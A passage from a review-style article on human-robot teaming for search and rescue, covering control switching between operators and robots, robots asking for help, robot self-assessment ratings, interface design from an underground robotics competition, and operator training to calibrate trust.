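The two newer conditions make a fairer comparison because the researchers rotated their order. People finished 18 seconds sooner when both they and the software could switch who was in control than when only the software could (p < 0.01), with slightly more workload. The experiment's best-controlled result therefore supports keeping the operator's ability to switch, but provides little evidence about whether to let the software switch too.

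A second experiment removed most of the practice problem. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, drove a real wheeled robot around part of a university building, using all three kinds of control in rotated order. In each of three areas, they had to find a hazard sign and a stuffed animal, either a meerkat representing a living victim or a teddy bear representing a dead one. After each area, they marked their finds on a paper floor plan. A box missing from the robot's map narrowed one office entrance, shiny surfaces disturbed the laser, and weak WiFi in one office delayed commands.

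| Average per run | Joystick only | Only the operator switches | Either may switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s |
| Collisions | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Changes of mode | None | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| Changes made by the software | None | None | 3.4 |

Human-initiative control beat the joystick by 38 seconds (p < 0.01). This gain was larger than the one in the maze, and the difficulties were more realistic. Mixed-initiative control fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. With only 12 people, the study cannot rule out that the software modestly helped or hurt.

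### Fighting for the controls

Chiou and colleagues blame what they call "conflict for control". Some operators drove up to a hazard sign to read its letters or to see it in better light. The destination they had set was the centre of the room, so the program registered the detour as a drop in performance and switched to autonomous navigation. The operator then pressed the button to take the robot back. The same thing happened when operators struggled through the narrowed entrance. The program pauses for a couple of seconds after each switch, but the operators' manoeuvres lasted longer.

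The averages fit this account. Mixed-initiative runs had six more mode changes than human-initiative runs, and the software made 3.4 changes per run. If operators reversed nearly all of these, the total would rise by six to seven.

Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer ($r$ = 0.68). The conflict may have slowed people down, or the software may have stepped in more for people who were already struggling. Longer runs also give the software more chances to switch. Many participants trusted the software in general but found it intrusive at times, and some thought it redundant because switching by hand was so easy.

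*I call shotgun!*, from 2004, also supports this. Novices did better when the robot drove and they stepped in than when they drove and the robot stepped in. Interrupting a human driver, which caused the trouble in the university building, may be harder to do well than interrupting a robot.

### Telling the software what the operator is doing

*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) tries to reduce the conflict by giving the switcher two more kinds of information. A webcam tracks the operator's head to judge whether they are paying attention to the screen. A separate program uses the robot's heading and its distance to each possible destination to estimate which one the operator is driving towards.

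The new rules take priority over the speed error. If the operator looks away while the robot is navigating by itself, the software lets it continue. If the operator looks away while driving a moving robot, the software takes over. If the operator is paying attention and seems to be exploring a place of interest, the software doesn't interfere, however slowly the robot is going. This last rule covers the operator who stops to read a sign.

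Thirteen people explored a simulated disaster site once with each version of the switcher. Average collisions fell from 1.23 with the old version to 0.23 with the new one, and the number of people who had no collisions rose from five to ten. The paper reports p = 0.23 for the difference in collisions, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.023, so the reported value is probably a mistake. Completion times hardly differed.

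Panagopoulos and colleagues also report significantly fewer conflicts. They counted these from participants' spoken reports and the experimenters' own impressions. Knowing which version was in use could have biased those impressions. A bigger limitation is that the experiment had no human-initiative condition. The new switcher is better than the earlier one, which had conflicted with operators, but it may be no better than letting operators switch control themselves with a button.

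Both kinds of information could mislead in a real search. The software needs to know the places of interest beforehand. A supervisor with several screens and a paper map constantly looks away from any one robot's picture, and a program that treats looking away as absence would keep taking control.

Negotiation is another way to avoid the conflict. Panagopoulos and colleagues describe one earlier scheme in which control changes hands only if the side that didn't propose the change agrees. In another, the person and the software bargain, making concessions over time. Requiring consent would have protected the people reading hazard signs. But it would also prevent a switch when the operator is too busy to answer, which is when automatic switching should help most. Giving the operator a few seconds to refuse before the change goes ahead would suit both situations.

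Blending the operator's steering with the robot's avoids discrete switches of control. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared blending with a take-over button on a simulated telepresence robot and found similar outcomes, so operators don't seem to lose much by using the button instead of blending.

When the link drops while a person is driving, the software has to take over, and the operator can't compete with it for control. Chiou and colleagues give lost communication and an incapacitated operator as reasons for automatic switching, and these may be the best reasons for it underground, although neither of their experiments tested these cases.

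### When should the robot ask?

A robot that asks for help leaves the decision with the operator, so if the request is mistaken, the operator only has to glance at it rather than struggle with the robot for control. Most people in the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues said they would welcome such requests, and the researchers later tested them in their outdoor trial with the Spot robot.

The simpler of their two alert systems used two fixed rules. One was the 12-second rule for a stuck robot. The other raised an alert when the explored area hadn't grown for ten seconds, even if the robot was moving. The second rule might have caught the mistake that most people missed in the tunnel simulator, when the robot went down a tunnel it had already explored.

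The other system learned when to ask for help. It uses the robot's recent movement and progress, the time since the last alert and a map of nearby obstacles to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and with a person's help. It also estimates the long-run value of asking and of carrying on, and asks when asking has the higher estimated value. The researchers trained it on 134 simulated episodes.

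Participants also had to check pictures of detected objects throughout each ten-minute session, as a search operator would.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts that led to a useful intervention | Not applicable | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

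Workload was highest without alerts, even though nothing interrupted the operators, because they had to keep checking the robot themselves. Several said alerts helped most while they were busy with the pictures. Trust did not differ significantly.

Multiplying the averages gives roughly eight useful alerts and nine wasted ones for the fixed rules, and seven useful and four wasted for the learned system. Yet people covered 14 per cent more ground with the learned system. Since it didn't produce more useful alerts, the gain may have come from better timing or fewer interruptions. The share of alerts counted as useful slightly overstates the learned system's advantage, because an alert counted only if progress came before the next one, and the fixed rules' more frequent alerts left less time for that.

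False requests are easier to count than missed ones. The researchers measured recovery time from the alert, so a request that came a minute late would score as well as a prompt one. People covered the least ground in the sessions without alerts, which gives a rough idea of how much missing requests can hurt performance.

In simulations, a much simpler program achieved about 60 per cent of the full system's improvement over the fixed rules. It makes the robot ask for help whenever predicted progress is low without help but not with it. With simulated experts, the robot explored 219 square metres using this program, compared with 199 using the fixed rules and 232 using the full system. With simulated novices, the figures were 205, 190 and 217. The simpler program would also be easier for a rescue team to inspect and adjust, but the researchers didn't try it on people.

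### Putting a price on a request

The learned system's designers chose to deduct one point for a needless alert, the same as for one time step without progress, while a helpful intervention earned at least six. These values don't correspond to anything an operator would recognise, such as minutes lost.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, count both kinds of mistake in human time. Before each attempt at a task, their program chooses between the robot's own controllers and a person with a gamepad. Let $c_d$ be the cost of having the person drive, and $c_f$ the cost of recovering the robot after a failure. If the robot would succeed with probability $p_r$ and the person with probability $p_h$, asking is cheaper when

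$$c_d + (1-p_h)\,c_f < (1-p_r)\,c_f,$$

which simplifies to

$$p_h - p_r > \frac{c_d}{c_f}.$$

In most of the experiments, the penalty for a failure was five times the penalty for a demonstration, so asking for help was worthwhile only if the person's chance of success was at least 20 percentage points higher than the robot's. Rigter and colleagues assumed that the person always succeeds, so the robot should ask whenever its own chance is below 80 per cent. If the person is a novice who succeeds only 70 per cent of the time, the robot should ask only when its own chance is below 50 per cent.

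The program estimates the robot's chance of success from earlier attempts, giving more weight to those that began in similar situations. It also favours controllers it has little data on, so the robot tries unfamiliar situations and learns from the result. Many older methods instead ask for help whenever the robot is uncertain. Trying first makes sense in a laboratory, where a failure wastes a few minutes, but in a collapsed building it can mean losing the robot. A team would therefore do better to let the robot experiment in training and have it ask for help early during a mission.

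The robot also learns from people's demonstrations, so it needs less help later. In a simulated block-pushing task, the total cost was 758 to 820 when the robot chose when to ask for help, compared with 934 to 1,029 when all the demonstrations were collected at the start. In simulated driving through a gap, however, collecting 130 demonstrations first had the lowest total cost.

The researchers also ran each method once on a real wheeled robot, which had to pass through a partly closed door 400 times. Both methods used 142 demonstrations. Choosing when to ask scored 442 and demonstrating first scored 517, which works out at 60 and 75 failures. With only one run of each, the difference could easily be chance. The method that chooses when to ask does so only before an attempt begins, so a robot that gets stuck halfway would need something like the alerts that Jiang and colleagues tested.

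### Whether people can act on the request

A well-timed request for help is useless if the person can't understand it. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, tested this with a browser game. One player wrote a request on the robot's behalf, and others, who couldn't ask questions about it, tried to carry it out by driving the robot, fetching an object or connecting two parts. Some of them saw labels or a guide to the controls, and others did not.

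People with the extra information succeeded 76 per cent of the time, and people without it 48 per cent. This gap remained even though the people writing the requests knew what their readers might be missing. When language models wrote the requests, the figures were 74 and 58 per cent. The researchers ran the two studies separately, so the less informed group's higher success rate may not be due to the writing. In the repair task, uninformed people did better with requests that described a part's shape or colour as well as naming it. A ground robot could likewise describe the doorway blocking it, instead of sending a planner error that only its engineers would recognise.

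People can also refuse a robot's requests. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) reports that negotiation raised acceptance from 55 to 86 per cent. In simulated tests, the robot could propose splitting a step into parts that the person was more likely to manage. The tasks involved handling objects beside one person, whereas a supervisor with three other robots may be right to refuse. A persuasive robot could pull the supervisor's attention away from one that needs it more.

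When an operator doesn't answer a robot's request for help, the time lost depends on what the robot does while it waits. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a system for teams of different robots, a robot suspends its own mission at some points of interest until the operator tells it where to take a measurement. If the operator is busy, the robot produces nothing. A robot that is free to move could take another job while it waits, so asking for help would waste much less of its time.

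### Language models as go-betweens

Language models could take on part of the supervisor's job, and researchers have tried them in related roles with robot arms. *LAMS* (2025) uses a language model to change what each direction on a simple joystick does as a task proceeds, so that a person can steer a complicated arm while still controlling every movement.

*Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) gives the software more to do. A person said what they wanted done to a used car battery, language models proposed an ordered list of actions, and a second check removed errors. The robots moved only after the person approved the list. In a small pilot with 14 such instructions, it took 198 seconds on average before the robots could act, compared with roughly 300 for planning by hand, and reported workload was low. The pilot had no comparison group.

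Approving a plan works when the parts lie still on a bench. Someone supervising robots underground would often have to approve a route from a partial map while other robots waited, and could easily start approving everything.

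## Which displays and training bring trust into line with what the robot can do?

A display or a training course improves calibration if operators then step in more often when the robot needs them and less often when it doesn't. Higher trust is not enough, because a reassuring screen can make people leave every robot alone, including the stuck ones. A simple score separates the two effects:

$$J = P(\text{steps in} \mid \text{help would improve the result}) - P(\text{steps in} \mid \text{it would not}).$$

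An operator who takes over in 60 per cent of both kinds of situation has a $J$ of zero. If a new display cuts both figures to 30 per cent, the operator trusts the robot more, but $J$ is still zero. Measuring $J$ requires knowing how the robot would have done alone, which few experiments can establish, but it is still a useful standard for judging them. The evidence is strongest for telling operators that a robot is in trouble or probably soon will be. Explanations have improved people's opinion of robots more reliably than they have improved results.

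### Faults, hazards and reasons

The CSIRO operator who learned of motor faults only when he next checked a robot told Robinson and colleagues that he wanted an alert system so he could get to robots sooner. Jiang and colleagues' outdoor trial with the Spot robot supports his request, since people covered more ground when the robot alerted them, although their trust scores hardly differed.

CSIRO's interface already had some alerts. In *Multi-modal User Interface for Multi-robot Control in Underground Environments*, Chen, O'Brien and colleagues describe a table that turned yellow or red when a robot had a problem, and a spoken message that named the robot. The operator's complaint therefore probably concerns faults that didn't trigger a warning. When a robot came back into radio range, the interface played the spoken messages the operator had missed, and he learned to treat them as a sign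 that the link had returned.

The other CSIRO operator's request for a map of dangerous ground was partly about trust. In Mission 10, when he could only watch, the Spot stayed out of the playground with the big rocks. He called this lucky, and said he would believe more in the robot if he knew it could sense the danger. He couldn't tell whether the Spot had avoided the rocks or had work elsewhere. A hazard map could have raised or lowered his trust appropriately by showing whether the robot had marked the rocks as dangerous or safe. He would then have had a reason to leave it alone near similar rocks, or known to keep it away from them.

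Team CoSTAR, the NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory's entry in the underground competition, found a similar need. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team combined its supervisor's tools in one application but left out the cost map, which shows the risk the robot's software assigns to the ground around it. The supervisor went back to the old program for part of the final to see that map. This is better evidence of a need than a wish expressed in an interview, but it doesn't show that the map improved his decisions.

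Operators also take over when they don't understand what a robot is doing. *How Could We Model Cohesiveness in Team Social Fabric in Human-Robot Teams* (Kruijff, 2012), a field report from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), describes what appears to be the Italian tunnel trial in which firefighters kept taking manual control. Seven people each operated the robot for about 45 minutes. It could navigate by itself and give basic spoken feedback, such as whether it could carry out an action. When something was unclear, operators switched from setting waypoints to giving small movement commands or driving the robot directly.

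Kruijff concludes that people won't delegate to a robot, however capable it is, if they don't know what to expect from it. But technical failures also frustrated these operators, and taking back control from a robot that behaves unpredictably can be the right decision. The trial didn't include a version of the robot that gave better explanations, so it is good evidence that confusion can lead to takeovers but weaker evidence that explanations would prevent unnecessary ones.

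While watching Mission 8, one of the CSIRO operators thought the robots had chosen paths that would leave them too little time to cover the course, but they covered it quickly. If he had been in control, he might have redirected them for no benefit. A display of the robots' plans might have prevented his mistake. Chen and colleagues propose an optional overlay that would show why a robot had or hadn't taken a task.

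### When the robot rates its own chances

A robot can also give the operator a prediction of how well it will do before it sets off. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested this online with 155 people. Each person guided simulated robots across a grid about 30 squares long, most of it dark until explored. Falling into a crater ended the task. Debris could knock a robot off course only while the robot was driving itself. People could switch between manual and automatic driving at any time, or abort.

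In some tasks, a message rated the robot's confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". The software simulated the task 100 times and compared the scores with a threshold. Write $U$ for the average amount by which the runs beat the threshold, counting runs below it as zero, and $L$ for the average shortfall, counting runs above it as zero. Confidence rises with the ratio of $U$ to $L$. The paper's formula for turning this ratio into a rating can't produce a "bad" one, so the researchers presumably used a different version. One that works is

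$$\text{confidence} = \frac{U}{U+L}.$$

A robot in the experiment scored 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for falling into a crater and −1 for each move, and the threshold was zero. If it reaches the goal in 30 moves in 80 per cent of simulations and falls into a crater after 15 moves in the rest, $U$ is 56, $L$ is 23 and confidence is 0.71. If it succeeds in only half the simulations, confidence drops to 0.38. The rating is therefore different from the probability of success, and it depends on the chosen threshold.

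Participants received either simulation-based or random ratings, and their robot either drove well or moved at random about half the time. Everyone also did some tasks without ratings. According to Conlon and colleagues, the simulations assumed that the robot would follow its best plan. Even the simulation-based ratings were therefore too optimistic for the erratic robots.

People failed less often with the calculated ratings than with none (p < 0.0001). The paper reports a moderate effect size (Cramér's V = 0.22), but its test statistic and number of tasks give 0.15, which most researchers would call small. The test also treats every task as independent, although each person did about eight. People aborted more tasks when they saw a rating, so some of the avoided failures may have been tasks they gave up on. Aborting can be worthwhile when the robot is expensive, but it leaves the search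 unfinished.

The ratings did not significantly increase trust in the robot's capability (p = 0.06) or reliability (p = 0.25), although the abstract mentions small increases. How well the robot drove had a much larger effect on trust. An accurate warning about a hard task ought to lower trust in the robot for that task, so the lack of a significant increase isn't evidence against the ratings.

People did more of the driving themselves after a "bad" or "very bad" rating, but they also tended to follow ratings that were random. A random rating changes when people take over without helping them choose better moments, so it can't raise $J$. It could lower $J$ if people follow the rating over what they can see on the map. A team should therefore check a robot's ratings against its actual results before showing them to operators.

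Some people still used automatic driving after a bad rating. Conlon and colleagues suggest looking for a bias towards automation, but some of these people may not have trusted the robot too much. The payment rules could also explain their choice. Participants began each task with 5 bonus points and lost 0.1 for each manual move, so they lost 3 points if they drove 30 squares by hand. They lost all 5 if the robot failed. Even someone who could drive the route safely would therefore keep more points on average by letting the robot drive, unless its chance of failing was above 60 per cent. People may also have let the robot cross clear ground and taken over near the craters.

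Other studies have tested similar ratings on the decision to launch. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes a study in which 255 online supervisors saw maps of delivery problems and decided whether to authorise or cancel each delivery. Conlon and colleagues report better trust and performance in preliminary results from a supervisory task with such ratings. A launch decision is simpler than the choice underground, where the operator must keep deciding after the robot has left.

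A rating made before launch can also go out of date when debris falls or the robot is damaged. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, developed a program that updates the rating during the mission. The program compares measurements, such as the robot's position, with what its simulations predicted. For each measurement, it calculates a surprise index, the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. If the lowest index falls below a threshold, the program runs the simulations again and issues a new rating.

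Choosing the threshold is difficult. If the predictions are exactly right, a continuous measurement such as position has a 5 per cent chance of an index below 0.05. With three independent measurements, the chance of at least one false trigger at each check is

$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%.$$

A false trigger does little harm if it only makes the robot recalculate its rating and the operator is told only when the rating changes. Conlon and colleagues tested the program on simulated and real robots, but demonstrated its use with a human supervisor only on a small scale. The program is a sensible way to deal with outdated ratings, but experiments still need to test whether it helps people step in at better moments.

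### Do explanations improve results?

Some robots plan with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method that weighs each action against all the situations the robot might be in. The chosen action can be the best available and still make no sense to the person supervising. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) start from the theory that people will trust a robot more accurately if they understand how it makes decisions. They cite studies in which explanations written by hand helped maintain trust in imperfect systems. In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, they cite hand-written explanations that helped maintain team performance.

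Maintaining performance is closer to what a search team needs than keeping trust high. If a robot fails at every third doorway, an explanation that keeps trust high may only delay a necessary takeover. Wang and colleagues compare explanations that software generates, which matters in the field because nobody can write explanations in advance for an unmapped cave.

In simulated search and rescue, explanations from a robot improved people's opinion of it but did not improve team performance or reduce workload. *Human factors of semi-autonomous robots for urban search and rescue*, a doctoral thesis (Gabrecht, 2016), compared a robot that gave explanatory feedback with one that gave only brief messages. People found the explanatory robot clearer, more competent and more efficient, and thought it malfunctioned less. In a later study, people rated more transparent robots as more trustworthy, though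 Gabrecht cautions that this result needs further investigation. Transparency did not improve team performance or reduce workload either.

Another of Gabrecht's findings may help explain why. In more complex tasks, people let the robot find more of the targets and missed more of its errors. Operators may therefore have the least time to read an explanation when they most need to question the robot. Some participants may also have failed to tell a reliable robot from a less reliable one because they hadn't noticed the robot's mistakes. A display that pointed out each mistake might have helped them more than one that gave reasons.

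The robot's reliability had a larger influence than anything Gabrecht showed on the screen. Only a robot that was right 97 per cent of the time on average significantly improved performance and saved time compared with driving entirely by hand. She considered that level of reliability out of reach in 2016. A better display might have helped people use a less reliable robot less, but designers don't usually measure success that way.

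A more recent, small experiment with a real robot by Ruan and colleagues also gives little reason to expect much from extra information alone. The added warnings didn't significantly change how long people drove, though driving time doesn't show whether they drove at the right moments.

### Commands that leave the robot driving

When an operator distrusts one of a robot's decisions, correcting that decision can do less harm than taking over. CSIRO's interface allows such corrections. In the 2019 round of the competition, the team controlled its robots with waypoints and joysticks, and the operator struggled to keep track of them all. In 2020, the robots explored largely without him, and the team realised that he could have given them useful directions. The team designed its 2021 interface to combine operator control with autonomous exploration.

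Chen and colleagues describe a 3D map that marks each job with a pin and draws a line from each robot through its jobs in the order it plans to do them. This lets the operator see where a robot plans to go before deciding whether to intervene. The operator can cancel or reassign a job from a menu on its pin, and can draw regions that raise or lower job priorities. Robots always take higher-priority jobs first, so the operator doesn't have to estimate how much each job is worth.

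In the final, the operator suspected there was a large unexplored area to the right of Bear, a tracked vehicle. He drew a low-priority region on the left and a high-priority one on the right. Bear went right and found a large cave. It might have gone there eventually anyway, but drawing the regions let the operator act on his hunch without driving.

Chen and colleagues also measured how each ground robot spent its time in the final. They counted time as "guided" when a robot was doing jobs the operator had assigned or prioritised, and as "direct" when the operator was teleoperating it or giving it waypoint commands.

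| Robot | Autonomous | Guided | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat (tracked) | 66% | 4% | 30% |
| Bear (tracked) | 12% | 16% | 72% |
| Bluey (Spot) | 14% | 73% | 13% |
| Bingo (Spot) | 11% | 73% | 17% |

As the designers intended, the two Spots explored distant parts of the course by themselves once the operator had shown them where to concentrate. Bear spent most of its time under direct control, partly because the operator used it as a moving radio relay after losing contact with both Spots. Better commands reduced the need to control robots that were working and in radio contact, but they couldn't make up for a lost connection.

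These results come from one expert operator, and the team didn't compare the interface with any other. The operator thought the interface was effective, but the priority regions he drew sometimes didn't cover the whole area he meant, so robots chose jobs he hadn't intended. An operator who didn't notice the gap could take over because he mistook a problem with the drawing tool for poor decisions by the robots.

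Partial manual control could help at narrow gaps. *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (Sriganesh, Maier and colleagues, 2024) describes a Carnegie Mellon University system with a "smart joystick" mode, in which the operator chooses the direction while a planner avoids obstacles and steers the robot through narrow spaces. The interface also offers only commands that the robots can carry out at that moment, which prevents some overtrust because operators can't request a mode that isn't working. But a missing button doesn't show why a command is unavailable, so it could leave operators guessing, as the vehicle's refusals did in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

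CoSTAR's mission assistant, Copilot, also frees the supervisor's attention, but does so by managing tasks. Preparing and launching four robots involved about 60 tasks. In an earlier round, a crew member had directed the supervisor through them from a paper checklist. Copilot schedules the tasks, carries out those it can, checks the results and retries failures before alerting the supervisor. In an early version, the supervisor no longer had to remember the tasks, but he still had to start and confirm most of them, which gave him another program to operate. The team therefore automated more of the work.

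In a 30-minute preliminary run at the 2021 final event, the team used Copilot and the new interface to send six ground robots into the course in 5 minutes and 31 seconds. In the 2020 round, without these tools, each robot took more than five and a half minutes on average. At that rate, the sixth robot would have entered after the 30-minute run ended. The improvement is too large to dismiss, but the team had more than a year between the events to improve other parts of the system, which may explain part of it.

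The team also designed the new interface to cut the time needed to review a possible artifact from about 90 seconds to 15. They used the time saved to show the supervisor nearly six times as many possible artifacts, so he probably gained little extra time to watch the robots.

Kaufmann and colleagues say that the supervisor came to trust the display enough to stop focusing on individual robots unless a critical task appeared. They hadn't yet formally assessed workload, and they report no measure of trust. The supervisor now also trusts Copilot to detect problems, so a fault it doesn't detect could go unseen for longer than before.

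### How much practice do operators need?

Operators who switch between driving and waypoint navigation keep improving for more than an hour. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* covers the Birmingham experiment in which 20 people guided a simulated robot to a victim and back five times. Each person first trained for 20 to 25 minutes. To pass, they had to finish an obstacle course within a time limit and without collisions, while coping with laser noise and the shape-matching task. An experimenter who was expert with the robot later did one run with each kind of control.

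| Measure | Control | First run | Fifth run | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | Human-initiative | 291 s | 280 s | 273 s |
| Time to finish | Mixed-initiative | 292 s | 282 s | 272 s |
| Changes of mode | Human-initiative | 4.7 | 3.0 | 4 |
| Changes of mode | Mixed-initiative | 6.0 | 3.7 | 5 |
| Time in autonomous navigation | Human-initiative | 84% | 79% | 63% |
| Time in autonomous navigation | Mixed-initiative | 71% | 77% | 59% |

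Over five runs, people closed 50 to 60 per cent of the speed gap with the expert. After about 75 minutes they were still significantly slower than he was, so they hadn't reached their limit. Some of the improvement probably came from remembering the route, which was the same every time, and that part wouldn't carry over to a new building.

The expert drove by hand more than the participants, and switched modes slightly more often than they did by the fifth run. Good training therefore doesn't always teach people to step in less. But novices shouldn't simply copy him, because he had no collisions, while all of theirs happened during manual driving. The useful skill is knowing when one's own driving will beat the robot's navigation, which depends on the driver as well as the robot.

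The researchers recommend introducing the controls and the robot's abilities step by step, and monitoring performance until it stops improving. For a rescue team, that is a better rule than training for a fixed number of hours. But speed through a familiar maze is an incomplete test, because a trainee can become fast without learning which places the robot can't handle.

### Learning from robots that nobody may touch

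Even very experienced operators can learn from watching. The two CSIRO operators had each done about 100 runs, half of them as lead operator, yet both thought more highly of the robots after missions in which they could only watch. One said the robots were more capable than he had given them credit for, though probably less efficient than when he could intervene. The other recommended showing such runs to new operators, because he and his colleague had long struggled with the urge to take over.

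When the operators took over, they couldn't see some of what the robots were able to do. In the missions where they could only watch, they could compare the robots' unaided performance with the decisions they had just made themselves on the same courses. A novice who only watches couldn't make that comparison.

The interviews also suggest how this method could produce overtrust. The operator who gave the strongest advice to leave the robots alone had watched Missions 4, 8 and 12, in which the robots found 13, 14 and 16 of the 16 artifacts. His colleague had watched Missions 2, 6 and 10. In one of them, a narrow passage stopped the robots and they found only seven artifacts. He said that the difficult narrow passages seemed to require an operator, and after his last mission he still thought the system wasn't reliable enough. Each man's conclusion fits the missions he happened to watch, though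 their temperaments may explain some of the difference.

A few good runs say little about how often a robot fails. If a trainee watches $n$ runs without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with them at the usual 95 per cent level is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

After three runs without a failure, the robot could still fail in up to 63 per cent of similar runs, and after ten, in up to 26 per cent. These limits apply only to similar ground, because a trainee who watches ten runs through wide corridors learns almost nothing about how the robot handles a narrow gap. A trainee who sees only these runs may come to trust the robot everywhere, which is the poor resolution that Lee and See warned about.

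A better set of training runs would include places where the robot succeeds, where it recovers slowly and where it fails. The runs should come from the current software, since one CSIRO operator said the autonomy had improved significantly in the previous six to twelve months. The instructor could pause each recording before the outcome and ask the trainee whether to step in. Simulator replays like those of Jiang and colleagues would suit this exercise because they can show what happened both with help and without it. The instructor could use the trainee's answers to calculate $J$ before and after training.
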